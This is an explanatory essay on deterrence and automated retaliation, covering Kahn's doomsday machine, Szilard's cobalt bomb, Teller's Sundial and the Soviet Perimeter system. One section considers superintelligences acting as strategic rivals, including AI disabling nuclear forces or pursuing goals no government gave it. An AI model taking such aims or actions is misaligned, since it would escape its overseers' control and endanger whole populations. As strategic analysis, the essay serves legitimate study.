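# Doomsday machines and automated retaliation as commitment devices between superintelligences

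## Second strikes and why a threat to retaliate may not be believed

In automated retaliation, a device detects that certain conditions hold, such as a devastating attack on its owner, and strikes back without anyone making a decision after the attack. The extreme case is the doomsday machine, which the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn described around 1960. It would answer an attack by destroying everyone, including its owner. Such devices are meant to make a threat that an enemy cannot doubt. The idea comes from Cold War nuclear strategy, and it matters again because very capable AI might one day endanger the weapons on which nuclear deterrence rests.

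Deterrence means keeping an adversary from acting by making it expect to lose more than it gains. A defender can deter by denial, convincing the attacker that the attack will fail, or by punishment, threatening to hurt the attacker even if the attack succeeds. McDermott, Lopez and Hatemi (2017), in *‘Blunt Not the Heart, Enrage It’*, describe the move from denial to punishment as a central change of the nuclear age, because a state can now lose completely and still devastate the winner. Kahn (1960), in *The Nature and Feasibility of War and Deterrence*, distinguished deterring a direct attack on one's own country from deterring lesser provocations. Direct attack is the harder case for a threat of punishment, because the country that has to retaliate may be nearly destroyed by then.

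### Striking second

A first strike is a surprise attack meant to destroy or paralyse a rival's ability to hit back. A second strike is retaliation by whatever forces survive. In the 1950s many Western writers assumed that once both superpowers had hydrogen bombs, neither could sanely attack the other. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the American research organisation RAND, rejected this view in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958). He argued that deterrence depends on the ability to strike back despite an attack, so counting weapons before the attack is a poor way to measure it.

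Wohlstetter took one of his examples from the journalist Richard Rovere, who had written that attacking would be folly for the Russians even if they had ten thousand missiles with warheads and the Americans had only ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. That is true only if the ten bombs reach their targets. Wohlstetter supposed that the ten bombers stood at ten separate sites, in shelters strong enough to survive anywhere outside the bomb crater, and he still put a bomber's chance of surviving on the order of one in a million. The figure depends on the missiles and bombers of his day, but the distinction between the weapons a country has and those it can deliver after being attacked still applies.

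He then listed six hurdles for a retaliatory force. It has to run safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, make and communicate the decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the defences there, and destroy its targets despite any shelters. It must clear all six, and a measure that helps with one may make another harder. For instance, submarines and airborne bombers are hard to find, but orders may not reach them because an enemy can jam long-distance communications or destroy the centres that send the orders.

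Wohlstetter said that two powers that could each destroy the other's retaliatory force were like gunfighters in an old Western. Waiting is extremely dangerous for both, because only the one who shoots first can reasonably hope to live. Even a government that sought no gain might see a first strike as the lesser risk if it feared an attack, or a disastrous defeat in some smaller war. Forces that can survive an attack remove much of the pressure on both sides to strike first.

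### Reasoning backwards from the second strike

Deterrence depends on the will to retaliate as well as on weapons that survive an attack. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary for most of the 1960s, wrote that a potential aggressor had to believe both that its target could destroy it and that the target had the will to do so. A short game shows why that will is hard to believe in. A decides whether to attack. If A attacks, B is ruined, but B's weapons survive and B decides whether to retaliate. The numbers below are illustrative, and higher is better.

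| What happens | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A does not attack | 0 | 0 |
| A attacks, B does not retaliate | 10 | −100 |
| A attacks, B retaliates | −100 | −101 |

Once the attack has landed, B gets −100 if it does not retaliate and −101 if it does. Retaliating recovers nothing that B has lost, and it may leave B slightly worse off, for example by drawing further strikes on the survivors. So B does not retaliate. A can work this out beforehand, so it expects 10 from attacking and 0 from holding back, and it attacks.

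Game theorists call this method backward induction. Slantchev (2014) uses it in *National Security Strategy*, a set of university lecture notes, to find the outcomes in which every threat is credible. It rules out an outcome in which B announces that it will retaliate, A believes B and does not attack, and neither has a reason to change its plan. B would drop its plan if A attacked, so a clear-sighted A should not believe the threat.

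The result depends on B losing something by retaliating, even if the loss is tiny. If B's payoff were −100 either way, B would be indifferent, and reasoning backwards would no longer determine what B does. The threat is less believable the more B has left after the first strike. The game theorists Brams and Kilgour note that a country which has suffered only some destruction would seem better off absorbing it than ensuring its own ruin in an all-out exchange. The philosopher Anthony Kenny wrote in *The Logic of Deterrence* that the target must think the threatener is mad if it believes the threat, or bluffing if it does not.

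The American journalist Jonathan Schell based his case against deterrence on the lack of any reason to retaliate once a first strike has destroyed the country. *The Fate of the Earth* (Schell, 1982) asks the reader to picture "leaders of nobody", sitting in shelters or circling in aircraft that have nowhere to land, with a working arsenal and no nation to defend. Their second strike would no longer serve its purpose, which was to prevent the first. Schell concluded that deterrence theory itself gives neither side a reason not to attack, but he called it an open question whether real leaders would retaliate.

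In "The End of the Future", his review of the book in the London Review of Books, Jeff McMahan agreed that retaliation would be pointless by then but denied that this makes the threat fail, because the desire for revenge can replace a rational motive. McDermott, Lopez and Hatemi later developed this idea into a full theory. They argue that the desire for revenge evolved in small groups partly because it deters attacks. In their view, it deters best when people want revenge for its own sake, without weighing the consequences, because then nobody can count on them to decide against retaliating. Pauly and McDermott also accept that carrying out a nuclear threat is irrational when massive retaliation would follow, but they add that a leader acting on emotion might do it anyway.

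This is a good reply for human beings. An attacker cannot be sure that the survivors will stop to weigh whether retaliation is worthwhile, and it has so much to lose that even a modest chance of retaliation may deter it. But the evidence is indirect. It comes from primates, ordinary human quarrels and decades without nuclear war, which may have other causes, and no leader has ever faced the choice that Schell describes. Relying on revenge also has a theoretical drawback. The political scientist Frank Zagare (2023) calls classical deterrence theory logically inconsistent and prefers a theory in which the players are always rational. Such players do face the problem in the game above, and the solution has to come from something other than B's later judgement.

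### Three ways for retaliation to fail

An attacker can escape retaliation if the victim's weapons are destroyed, if nobody can send the order to use them, or if the survivors decide not to use them. The first two correspond to Wohlstetter's hurdles of surviving the attack and communicating the decision, and the third is the problem in the game.

Automation helps least when a first strike destroys the weapons, because a machine can't fire them either. It could fire before the incoming weapons land, but then it would be acting on a warning that may be mistaken. The alternative is to hide, harden or spread out the weapons, which works with or without automation.

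Automated retaliation is more useful when the order to retaliate cannot get through. An attack on the leaders and communications needed to give that order, rather than on the weapons, is called decapitation. It is tempting wherever few people have the authority to launch. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, note that as far as the public knows, only the US president can order a launch, so an assassination could weaken the country's ability to respond until it was clear who had taken over. A government can guard against this by giving more people launch authority in advance or by building a device that needs no order.

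Each new British prime minister writes identical letters to the commanders of the country's four nuclear-armed submarines, telling them what to do if an attack has destroyed Britain and killed everyone in authority. Forces News, in *The mysterious instructions to Britain's Trident-armed subs in case of nuclear apocalypse*, lists four possible instructions: retaliate, do not retaliate, use your own judgement, or place the submarine under American or Australian command if possible. The letters solve the problem of lost communications, since the order is already on board, but they leave it as uncertain as before whether Britain would choose to retaliate. Denis Healey, a former defence secretary, said that he would have found it "very, very difficult indeed" to agree to using a nuclear weapon, because most of the dead would be innocent civilians. James Callaghan, a former prime minister, said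 that using it would mean the deterrent had failed, but that he would have done it if he had felt it necessary. An enemy reading both statements would learn that Britain's response depends on who wrote the letters, but could not check what they say because they stay sealed.

### Binding oneself in advance

The American economist Thomas Schelling described the general problem, and a way out of it, before Wohlstetter wrote. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) considers threats that the threatener "has no incentive to carry out either before the event or after". The threatener may still have good reason to bind itself to carry them out, because a threat that succeeds never has to be carried out. Schelling claimed more generally that a bargainer may be able to restrict an opponent's choices only by first giving up some of its own.

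In his simplest example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 but would like to pay $16,000. Saying "I will go no higher" achieves little, since the seller knows that the buyer would. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him. This makes his claim true, and the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

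An arrangement like this bet is a commitment device, meaning that it removes or heavily penalizes the option of going back on one's word. In the game between A and B, a device that retaliates by itself deletes the row in which A attacks and B does nothing. A would then get −100 from attacking and 0 from not attacking, so it does not attack, and B gets 0 instead of −100 because it has fewer choices. The press release for the 2005 Nobel economics prize, which Schelling shared, listed among his results that a party can strengthen its position by openly worsening its own options.

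Many commitment devices, such as staking a reputation, signing a contract or, as with the house, making a bet, leave the choice in place but attach a penalty to it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), which studies how the United States could convincingly promise not to use powerful AI to threaten other states' survival, calls this "tying hands" and distinguishes it from measures that make the forbidden act difficult or impossible. A penalty for failing to retaliate would hardly move a ruined country, which has little reputation left to protect and may have no court to fear, but taking the choice away still works. McDermott, Lopez and Hatemi draw a similar conclusion from psychology, arguing that deterrence needs a policymaker who is either truly vengeful or able to bind the state to a policy as automatic and irreversible as revenge.

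Schelling also described how self-binding can fail. A commitment that the other side cannot see or understand gives up flexibility for no benefit. A commitment that someone can undo is weaker than it looks. For example, the seller of the house might pay the third party to cancel the bet. If two bargainers commit themselves by letter and the letters cross in the post, both are stuck with incompatible positions. A house sale would then fall through, but between armed rivals the same accident could set off what both were trying to prevent.

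### When the rivals are superintelligences

A superintelligence is an AI system, or a group of AI systems acting as one, that is far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task, including strategy and weapons research. Two superintelligences are rivals when each could gain by disabling the other or whatever the other serves.

The more familiar possibility is that the superintelligences act for states, so A and B are still governments, but with much better tools. Goldstein and Salib discuss a claim by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that superintelligent systems could locate an enemy's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones before they could be used to retaliate. AI might also interfere with the systems that carry launch orders. Goldstein and Salib are not convinced that either would succeed, because the weapons are not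 networked, submarines are scattered across the ocean, and physics limits how far engine noise carries usable information through seawater. Patell and Guest are similarly cautious, and note that a decisive advantage would require cutting the expected harm from retaliation to a level the attacker could accept. But a state could worry about losing its second strike without being certain that it would. Goldstein and Salib expect that some states might respond with "dead hand" systems that launch automatically, which they call extraordinarily dangerous.

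A superintelligence might instead pursue goals that no government gave it, and parts of the nuclear argument would then need rethinking. Destroying a state usually leaves some people who could decide what to do next, but destroying an AI system's hardware might leave no decision-maker unless copies were running elsewhere. A desire for revenge is also harder to assume. Evolution may have given people that desire, but an AI system has a different history, though one that learned from human writing might have picked up something similar. A threat to kill a human population would deter only a rival that needed or cared about those people.

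### Trigger and payload

Any device for automated retaliation has two parts, a trigger and a payload. The trigger is the set of sensors and rules for detecting an attack. The payload is the harm the device does when it fires. Schelling's small-scale example is a person who visibly carries explosives that will inevitably kill both the carrier and any assailant. The explosives are the payload, and whatever sets them off during an assault is the trigger.

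Kahn's doomsday machine combines an automatic trigger with a payload able to kill everyone, but either can exist without the other. An automatic trigger could launch an ordinary arsenal, and a doomsday payload could wait for a human order. An automatic trigger can solve the problems of lost orders and survivors unwilling to retaliate. The payload determines whether anything is left to fire and whether it would hurt the attacker enough.

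British submarines follow a procedure that shows what rule an automated trigger might use, although on the submarines a human commander makes the judgement. According to Forces News, one of the checks on whether the British government still functions is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. In 2004 a power cut took the station off the air for 15 minutes, and submarines on patrol reportedly went on nuclear alert briefly. Schelling wrote that no threat is too large for the purpose of deterrence, since a threat that succeeds is never carried out. For an automated system, this holds only if a false alarm, such as a power cut, never sets off the trigger.

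## Kahn's doomsday machine and the cobalt bomb

Herman Kahn described a doomsday machine in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), a book based on lectures he had given at Princeton. Air Force Magazine later printed a shortened version of the passage as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014). Kahn asked readers to assume that about $10 billion would buy a device whose only function was to destroy all human life. Its owner would protect it from attack, perhaps by putting it thousands of feet underground, and connect it to a computer with reliable links to hundreds of sensors all over the United States. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the country, the computer would trigger the device.

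This design deals with each way an attacker might escape retaliation. The device is too deep to destroy, it needs no order from leaders who may be dead, and no survivor can decide against using it. It also avoids several of the hurdles Albert Wohlstetter listed for a retaliatory force, because a weapon that kills everyone from where it sits does not have to reach enemy territory, get past its defences or destroy sheltered targets. Kahn wrote that, apart from problems such as coding errors, the machine would seem to be the "ideal" deterrent against a direct attack.

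The rule of five explosions makes a single accident or stray bomb less likely to set off the device. But an enemy that knew the rule could explode four bombs without triggering it, so the United States would still need some other answer to a small attack.

Kahn assumed a price of ten billion dollars, about a fifth of what the United States then spent on defence in a year. He seems to have thought that someone could really build the machine. Daniel Ellsberg, a former RAND colleague who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, describes Kahn's claims in a book excerpt on the website of WTTW, a Chicago broadcaster. By Ellsberg's account, Kahn wrote that he could design such a device, that it would take no more than ten years to produce, and that it would be relatively cheap.

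### The two variants

Kahn's first machine responds only to nuclear explosions on American soil. He then imagined a version, the Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine, that would also deter lesser acts, from severe aggression against other countries down to minor provocations. Its computer would be "well-informed" about world affairs. The United States would write a detailed criminal code for the Soviet Union and tell the Soviets that any violation the computer detected would end the world.

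The payload is the same as before, but the events that trigger it are much harder to detect. Sensors can count nuclear explosions fairly reliably. Telling an invasion from a military exercise, or a government's agents from criminals acting alone, takes judgement, and a mistake would kill everyone. Kahn also expected the Soviets to hurry to build their own machine with its own criminal code, which would almost certainly conflict with the American one.

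The Homicide Pact Machine keeps the automatic response to a nuclear attack but reduces the payload. If deterrence fails, each side destroys the other without deliberately killing the rest of the world. Kahn thought its major advantage was that it spared a country the "bizarre situation" of being killed by its own equipment. He wrote that intellectuals might not care about the difference, but that policymakers and practical men prefer being killed by the other side. He considered the idea dangerous because some people no longer found it bizarre.

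### Six features of a deterrent

Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not accident-prone and controllable, according to *Herman Kahn* (Wohlstetter, 2010), a compendium of Kahn's writing on nuclear strategy. "Inexorable" means that the enemy cannot stop the deterrent after doing the forbidden thing, and "persuasive" means that the enemy understands the deterrent and believes in it.

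The table below scores the three machines. Kahn's text directly supports the low marks for control and the worry about coding errors. Most other entries are inferences from how the machines would work.

| Feature | Doomsday Machine | Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine | Homicide Pact Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frightening | Very high: everyone dies | Very high: everyone dies | High: both countries are destroyed |
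| Inexorable | High: nobody can intervene after five explosions | High for violations that the computer detects, but some may escape it | High only if enough weapons survive and reach the enemy |
| Persuasive | High if the enemy is sure that the machine exists, because the rule is simple | Lower: the enemy cannot be sure how the computer will read the rules | Fairly high: the rule is simple, but the enemy may hope to block the retaliation |
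| Cheap | Yes, at Kahn's assumed price | Less so: it needs worldwide intelligence | Less so: it needs forces that can survive and get through |
| Not accident-prone | Doubtful: a coding error could end the world | Poor: there are many rules and many chances to misjudge | Doubtful: a similar error would destroy two countries |
| Controllable | No | No | Hardly, though the harm is smaller |

None of Kahn's three machines scores well on control. The Doomsday Machine does best on the features that make an enemy afraid to attack. The Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine covers more kinds of aggression but is worse on almost every feature, because each forbidden act adds another way to trigger the payload by mistake. The Homicide Pact Machine is somewhat less frightening and less certain, but its failure would be less terrible.

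### Why Kahn rejected the machine

Kahn granted that the Doomsday Machine gives deterrence the best possible chance of working, but still called it "totally unsatisfactory". His main reason was that deterrence might fail, and a failure "kills too many people and kills them too automatically", with no chance for anyone to intervene or make a final decision. Schelling's remark that no threat is too large applies to threats that succeed, so it does not address Kahn's concern about failure.

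Suppose, for illustration, that with ordinary forces there is a 1% chance each year of a nuclear war that kills 100 million people. A doomsday machine cuts the chance to 0.1%, but a war would then kill all three billion people alive in 1960. Expected deaths rise from one million a year to three million, even though war is ten times less likely, and that doesn't count the loss of all future generations.

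Kahn also found a version without the computer, in which leaders would decide whether to set off the device, unsatisfactory. He thought that neither NATO nor the United States, and possibly not even the Soviet Union, would spend billions of dollars to give a few individuals the power of life and death over the world. In his view, most decision-makers would rather accept a large risk of surprise attack, or make concessions amounting to surrender, than buy a Doomsday Machine. He had once been wary of discussing the idea in case "some colonel" issued an official requirement for it, but was surprised to find that everyone thought the machine unacceptable.

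Kahn also worried about how others would see the machine. Many people would consider building one the most provocative thing a country could do short of attacking, and some would consider it more provocative than an attack. As John Wohlstetter documents, Kahn argued more generally that a deterrent must not look too dangerous to its owner, allies, neutrals or even the enemy. He guessed that perhaps two-thirds of the world's people had no part in the American quarrel with the Russians, yet a doomsday machine would threaten them all. An enemy that felt too insecure might take drastic action to end its anxiety.

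Kahn's forecast about who would build the machine was narrower than his objection to it. He expected the superpowers to refrain mainly because they were satisfied with much of what they had or, in the Soviet case, expected to gain more without excessive risk. That reasoning does not apply to a desperate government, and elsewhere in the book he predicted that some countries would acquire advanced military technology while still ambitious or desperate enough to "gamble all".

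Many people nevertheless remember Kahn as the machine's champion. A review of his work in The New York Review of Books in the mid-1960s described his public image as "Our Lord of the Doomsday Machine". Linda Hall Library's short biography *Herman Kahn* (2022) says he "proposed the idea", which is true only in the sense that he thought it up and described it. He said he used exaggerated devices to clarify the strategic thinking of the day. The editors of Air Force Magazine explained in their introduction to the passage that he wanted to show where the prevailing view of nuclear war led. On that view, any war would be total, instant and unstoppable, whereas Kahn wanted leaders to have options between surrender and the end of the world.

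Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) did much to spread the idea of a doomsday machine. Ellsberg writes that Kubrick discussed the machine with Kahn and borrowed both the name and the concept. In the film, the Soviet Union has installed such a device but not yet told anyone when a rogue commander sends American aircraft to attack, and a single bomb from one of them sets it off. The device uses hydrogen bombs jacketed with a fictional cobalt compound, but that idea goes back to a radio programme broadcast ten years before Kahn's book.

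### Szilard and the cobalt bomb

In early 1950 President Truman ordered work to develop a hydrogen bomb. Albert Einstein warned that a successful one would make it technically possible to poison the atmosphere with radioactivity and so end all life. Two weeks later, on 26 February, the physicist Leo Szilard explained how someone might do this on purpose, in an American radio discussion with Hans Bethe, Harrison Brown and Frederick Seitz. The University of Chicago published the conversation as a pamphlet, *The Facts about the Hydrogen Bomb* (Bethe, Brown and colleagues, 1950).

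Bethe pointed out that hydrogen bombs release neutrons, which turn some of the nitrogen in the air into radioactive carbon. Szilard replied that it would take a very large number of ordinary hydrogen bombs to endanger life this way. But most natural elements become radactive when they absorb neutrons, so a bomb-maker could add an element chosen to make the fallout much more dangerous. Physicists now call this salting a bomb, after the expression about salting the earth so that nothing grows.

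Szilard estimated that fifty tons of neutrons would be plenty to kill everybody on Earth, which meant detonating about 500 tons of heavy hydrogen. He did not mention cobalt during the broadcast, but gave it as an example in a footnote he added when the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (1950) printed the conversation that April. In the footnote, he put the total radiation dose per person at about 10,000 roentgens (r, a unit of exposure). A dose of 1,000 r would kill if received within a short time, but Szilard noted that killing someone over several years takes more.

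Cobalt suits this purpose because its radioactive form decays at an intermediate rate. Ordinary cobalt that absorbs a neutron becomes cobalt-60, which emits penetrating gamma rays and has a half-life of 5.27 years. The fraction left after *t* years is (1/2)^(*t*/5.27), or about 88% after one year and a thousandth after 53. An isotope that decayed within days would lose most of its radioactivity before it had spread around the world, and people could wait in shelters until it was gone. One that took thousands of years would emit its radiation too slowly to be as dangerous. Cobalt-60 radiates intensely but lasts long enough to spread around the world and outlast most shelters' food supplies.

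An hour after the explosion, fallout from an ordinary hydrogen bomb is about 15,000 times as intense as cobalt-60 from a salted bomb of similar size, but it decays much faster. The two are roughly equal after six months. The cobalt-60 is 8 times as intense as the ordinary fallout after a year, and 150 times as intense after five years. So salting adds little to the danger in the first weeks, and its main effect is to keep land uninhabitable for much longer.

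Brown asked whether a country could use shorter-lived radioactivity to kill an enemy's population while sparing its own. Szilard answered that this would take far fewer bombs, but that the material would have to reach the right country, perhaps on the westerly winds, and nobody knew whether the weather would allow it. They agreed that it would be easier to kill all the people in the world than just some of them, which Brown called an "ironical conclusion."

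### The reaction to Szilard's warning

David Lilienthal, recently retired as chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, attacked the four scientists a few days later as "oracles of annihilation". He complained that they spread hopelessness and might be giving the Russians ideas. In a letter to the New York Herald Tribune, which the Bulletin reprinted, Szilard replied that Lilienthal had called their statements frightening but had not called them untrue. If a house is on fire, he wrote, nobody should keep it secret for fear of scaring the occupants.

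In *The Hydrogen Bomb* (Engineering and Science, 1950), the physicist Robert Bacher wrote that some public statements about the bomb described events that were physically possible but too improbable to deserve serious consideration at the moment. The Bulletin asked James Arnold, a chemist at the University of Chicago, to check whether Szilard's weapon was possible, and later in 1950 he concluded that it was feasible. Such a weapon might still not kill everyone, because Szilard's dose of 10,000 r depends on the cobalt spreading uniformly over the Earth's surface.

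### Would the fallout kill everyone?

Fallout spreads unevenly because wind carries it in plumes and rain washes it out in some places but not others, so some areas downwind of an explosion receive very little. Cobalt-60 has a half-life of 5.27 years, so about 12% of the total dose arrives in the first year. By Szilard's figures, a person living in the open on evenly contaminated ground would receive about 1,200 r in that year. This is above his figure for a lethal dose, but a body can withstand more radiation over twelve months than all at once. In a region that received a tenth of the average fallout, the first year's dose would be about 120 r, and many people there would probably live.

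Shelter would reduce the dose further. Survivors could also clear small areas, but not a continent, by scraping off the contaminated topsoil and burying it. It is also somewhat uncertain how much cobalt-60 a bomb would produce. In 1957 British scientists put cobalt pellets in a test bomb at Maralinga in Australia to measure the explosion, and the cobalt absorbed far fewer neutrons than expected. That test was small and had a different purpose, so it is weak evidence of what a deliberate design would achieve. There is no firm evidence that any country has built a cobalt bomb.

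Enough salted bombs could still make large regions uninhabitable for decades and kill enormous numbers of people. But to kill everyone, the fallout would have to spread evenly, which is unlikely given the weather. Uneven fallout also makes the bombs a weaker deterrent, because an attacker might hope that most of it would land on somebody else.

The same uncertainty came up when a page apparently describing a Russian nuclear torpedo leaked in 2015. According to the page, the weapon was meant to contaminate wide areas, making them useless for military or economic activity for a long time. A Russian government newspaper speculated that the warhead would be a cobalt bomb, but nobody has confirmed this. Edward Geist, a researcher who wrote about the design, argued that Russian decision-makers would have little confidence that the contamination would land where they wanted it.

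### Teller's Sundial

A bomb might also become a doomsday payload if it were big enough. The physicist Edward Teller, a leading advocate of the hydrogen bomb, was already thinking along these lines during the Second World War. In *In Search of a Bigger Boom* (Wellerstein, 2012), the historian Alex Wellerstein repeats a story that Teller kept a list of imaginary weapons on a blackboard at Los Alamos, with a delivery method beside each. The method for the largest was "Backyard", because the bomb would probably kill everyone on Earth wherever it went off.

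In July 1954 Teller told a secret meeting of the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers that his laboratory at Livermore was working on two bombs, Gnomon and Sundial. Gnomon would yield 1,000 megatons, equal to a billion tons of TNT, and would set off Sundial, which would yield 10,000 megatons (Wellerstein 2021, *An unearthly spectacle*). The largest bomb ever exploded, the Soviet Tsar Bomba of 1961, yielded 50 megatons. Sundial would have been 200 times as powerful as Tsar Bomba and about 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

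One of the advisers was shocked and said it would contaminate the Earth. The committee's chairman, the physicist I. I. Rabi, dismissed the proposal as an "advertising stunt". But Wellerstein shows that Livermore worked on Gnomon for several years and planned to test a prototype in 1956. The test never took place, and most of what Teller told the committee remains secret.

Even Sundial would not have destroyed the world by heat alone. A 1963 study suggested that a 10,000-megaton bomb exploding 28 miles up could start fires across an area 500 miles wide, which is roughly the size of France and about a third of one per cent of the Earth's land. The bomb could have killed people everywhere only through fallout, which spreads unevenly, as already described, or through smoke from the fires blocking sunlight and ruining harvests.

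### An automatic trigger does not need a doomsday payload

Szilard assumed that people would decide whether to set off his cobalt bombs, whereas Kahn left the decision to a computer. The table sorts the main examples by trigger and payload.

| | Payload meant for an enemy | Payload meant to kill everyone |
|---|---|---|
| **Fires automatically** | Kahn's Homicide Pact Machine | Kahn's Doomsday Machine and Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine; the device in *Dr. Strangelove* |
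| **A person decides** | British submarines carrying sealed letters | Szilard's cobalt bombs; Kahn's Doomsday Machine without its computer |

The columns describe what the weapons are meant to do, which may differ from what they would do. A war with ordinary nuclear weapons could kill people far outside the warring countries if smoke from burning cities cooled the climate, and a cobalt bomb might leave many people alive. Sundial would have needed a person to set it off, but it is hard to place in a column because nobody knows how far its effects would have reached.

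Without an automatic trigger, a larger payload can make a threat to retaliate harder to believe. In the earlier game, retaliating left B only slightly worse off, but a doomsday payload would kill all of B's survivors. Szilard imagined Russia losing a long war and threatening to kill everybody unless the Americans stopped advancing. Brown asked whether any nation would do it. Szilard said he did not know, but that either side might make the threat, and asked "who will take the risk" of ignoring it. Like the desire for revenge, such a threat works because the enemy doubts what people might do, and Kahn's computer was supposed to remove that doubt.

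A doomsday payload does not have to reach the enemy to work. Szilard wrote in his reply to Lilienthal that the harder it was to deliver hydrogen bombs to specific targets, the greater the temptation to salt them would be. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, by the blogger pimpale, describes how delivery could become difficult again. AI-driven engineering might make it affordable to put about 100,000 missile interceptors in space, enough to stop most of the missiles that survived a first strike. The essay lists salted bombs among the possible counters. A country facing such a defense could automate its retaliation and still have nothing get through, so it might want a weapon it could detonate on its own territory.

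An automatic trigger can deter an attack without threatening the whole world if ordinary missiles can still reach their targets. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system was designed to retaliate with an ordinary nuclear arsenal after the leadership was dead, so it belongs in the table's left-hand column. Its row depends on how much of the launch decision the designers left to people.

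## Perimeter, the Soviet system for retaliating after the leadership is dead

Perimeter is a system for passing launch orders to Soviet, and now Russian, nuclear missiles after an attack has killed the country's leaders or cut them off. Western writers often call it the Dead Hand. It uses command rockets, which carry radio transmitters instead of warheads and broadcast the launch order as they fly over the missile fields. Missiles that receive the order can launch without their crews. Nobody disputes this, but the people who built and ran Perimeter disagree about whether it could also issue the order automatically.

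### The fear of decapitation

Varfolomei Korobushin was deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operate the land-based missiles, and responsible for their control systems. In 1992 he told an American interviewer that from the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s he had firmly believed the United States was willing and able to strike first. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) includes his account, one of dozens of interviews that the contractor BDM conducted for the Pentagon. Vitalii Kataev, a Communist Party defence official who sat in on the conversation, said his department had treated the early 1980s as a pre-war period and kept someone on duty every night. When the United States deployed Pershing II missiles in Europe, Kataev reasoned that they could not reach most Soviet missile sites, so their only possible target was the leadership in Moscow.

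The Soviet Union had particular reason to fear an attack on its leaders, because so few people could order a launch. Jeffrey Lewis, an American expert on nuclear weapons, argues that the leaders of this very hierarchical state always feared that everything beneath them would collapse if they died. Khodorkovsky (2026), in *Could a machine give Russia’s nuclear launch order?*, reports his view. (Mikhail Khodorkovsky is an exiled opponent of the Russian government.)

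The leaders also had little time. According to Korobushin, satellites could detect American missiles about 30 minutes before they landed, but the Soviet military did not treat an attack as confirmed until radar had tracked the missiles, about 14 minutes before the first impact. The launch order then took 13 seconds to reach every site. Korobushin thought this left enough time to launch before the first impact, even if the leaders needed ten minutes to decide. Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, told the same interviewer that the people who really understood the Soviet forces did not believe those forces could absorb an attack and then respond effectively, if at all.

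### From activation to launch

The sequence begins with a preliminary command, which only the supreme commander can issue. It connects the parts of the command system so that a launch order can pass through them, but it does not launch anything. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a reference book on Russian nuclear weapons, says that the system probably cannot send a launch order without this command. The supreme commander would normally issue it after the early-warning system detected an attack, but could do so earlier in a crisis.

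Reserve command posts then wait for orders from the central one. A reserve post can order a launch by itself only if three conditions hold:

1. The supreme commander has authorised this kind of retaliation in advance, probably at the same time as issuing the preliminary command.
2. The post's equipment confirms that it has lost contact with the supreme commander.
3. Detectors have registered nuclear explosions on national territory. The chapter mentions seismic sensors, and Korobushin listed light, radioactivity and blast pressure.

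Herman Kahn's imaginary computer only counted explosions. Under the Soviet rules, the decision to retaliate can pass from the leaders only if the system detects explosions and also loses contact with the leadership, so a broken cable alone is not enough.

The launch order goes to the command rockets. Some of these stood in silos that, by Korobushin's figures, could withstand more than twice the blast pressure of ordinary Soviet missile silos. The rockets take off and transmit the order and the authorisation codes for 20 to 50 minutes. Surviving missiles in silos can then launch with no action by their crews. Submarines and bombers can probably receive the signal too, directly or through relay stations.

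Strictly speaking, Perimeter is only the channel that uses the command rockets. Pavel Podvig, an independent analyst who has studied Russian nuclear forces for decades, writes in *Is the Dead Hand back?* (2026) that "Dead Hand" better describes the whole approach, in which the leaders enable a launch in advance and reserve posts can complete it without them. He stresses that Russia also has other reserve channels and command posts, some of them in aircraft.

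### The test of 13 November 1984

On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet long-range missiles that took off 40 minutes apart. The launches looked like a routine test. Bruce Blair, a nuclear analyst who had once been an American missile launch officer, later learned from Russians who had designed and operated the system that this was an exercise of the Dead Hand. American officials confirmed key details. Blair (1993), in *Russia’s Doomsday Weapons*, an article for The New York Times, reconstructed what happened:

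1. The Soviet General Staff, working from a simulated war room in Leningrad, sent what Blair called a "fail deadly" message to a radio station near Moscow. (In a fail-deadly system, losing contact or control leads towards firing. It is the opposite of fail-safe.) The message contained part of the codes that unlock the missiles, and it allowed the station to act on its own.
2. The station sent a launch order to a command rocket at Kapustin Yar, a test site in southern Russia.
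3. The command rocket flew within radio range of Kazakhstan and relayed the order from space to an SS-18, one of the largest Soviet missiles.
4. The SS-18 left its silo and flew to a target area on the Kamchatka peninsula, in the far east of the country.

In a real war, the station would have waited until its instruments detected nuclear explosions nearby and a break in contact with the General Staff. It would then have sent the order through a buried antenna, reaching command rockets up to 600 miles away.

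The exercise is good evidence that the second half of the system worked, since an order travelled from a radio station to a rocket and on to a missile. It is much weaker evidence that the trigger worked, because there were no nuclear explosions around Moscow for the sensors to detect. The test also used only one receiving missile and took place in peacetime, with all the equipment undamaged. Perimeter went on duty two months later, in January 1985.

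### How automatic was it?

Blair wrote in 1993 that the system needed only a small team at the radio station to carry out certain mechanical procedures, and was otherwise automated. One of his sources was Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had worked on Soviet nuclear command and control. Khodorkovsky reports that Yarynich later corrected this account, saying that the final decision belonged to people in a protected command post. The journalist David Hoffman, in *The Dead Hand* (2009), describes duty officers who had a real choice, and Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, says there were three.

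Both accounts put officers in the bunker who must act before the rockets can launch. The officers could refuse, whatever their instructions say, so the accounts mostly disagree about whether they would feel free to do so. The journalist Nicholas Thompson asked Yarynich what he would do alone in the bunker. "I cannot say if I would push the button," he replied. In his Wired article *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, Thompson (2009) also raises the possibility that soldiers trained to follow checklists would simply launch.

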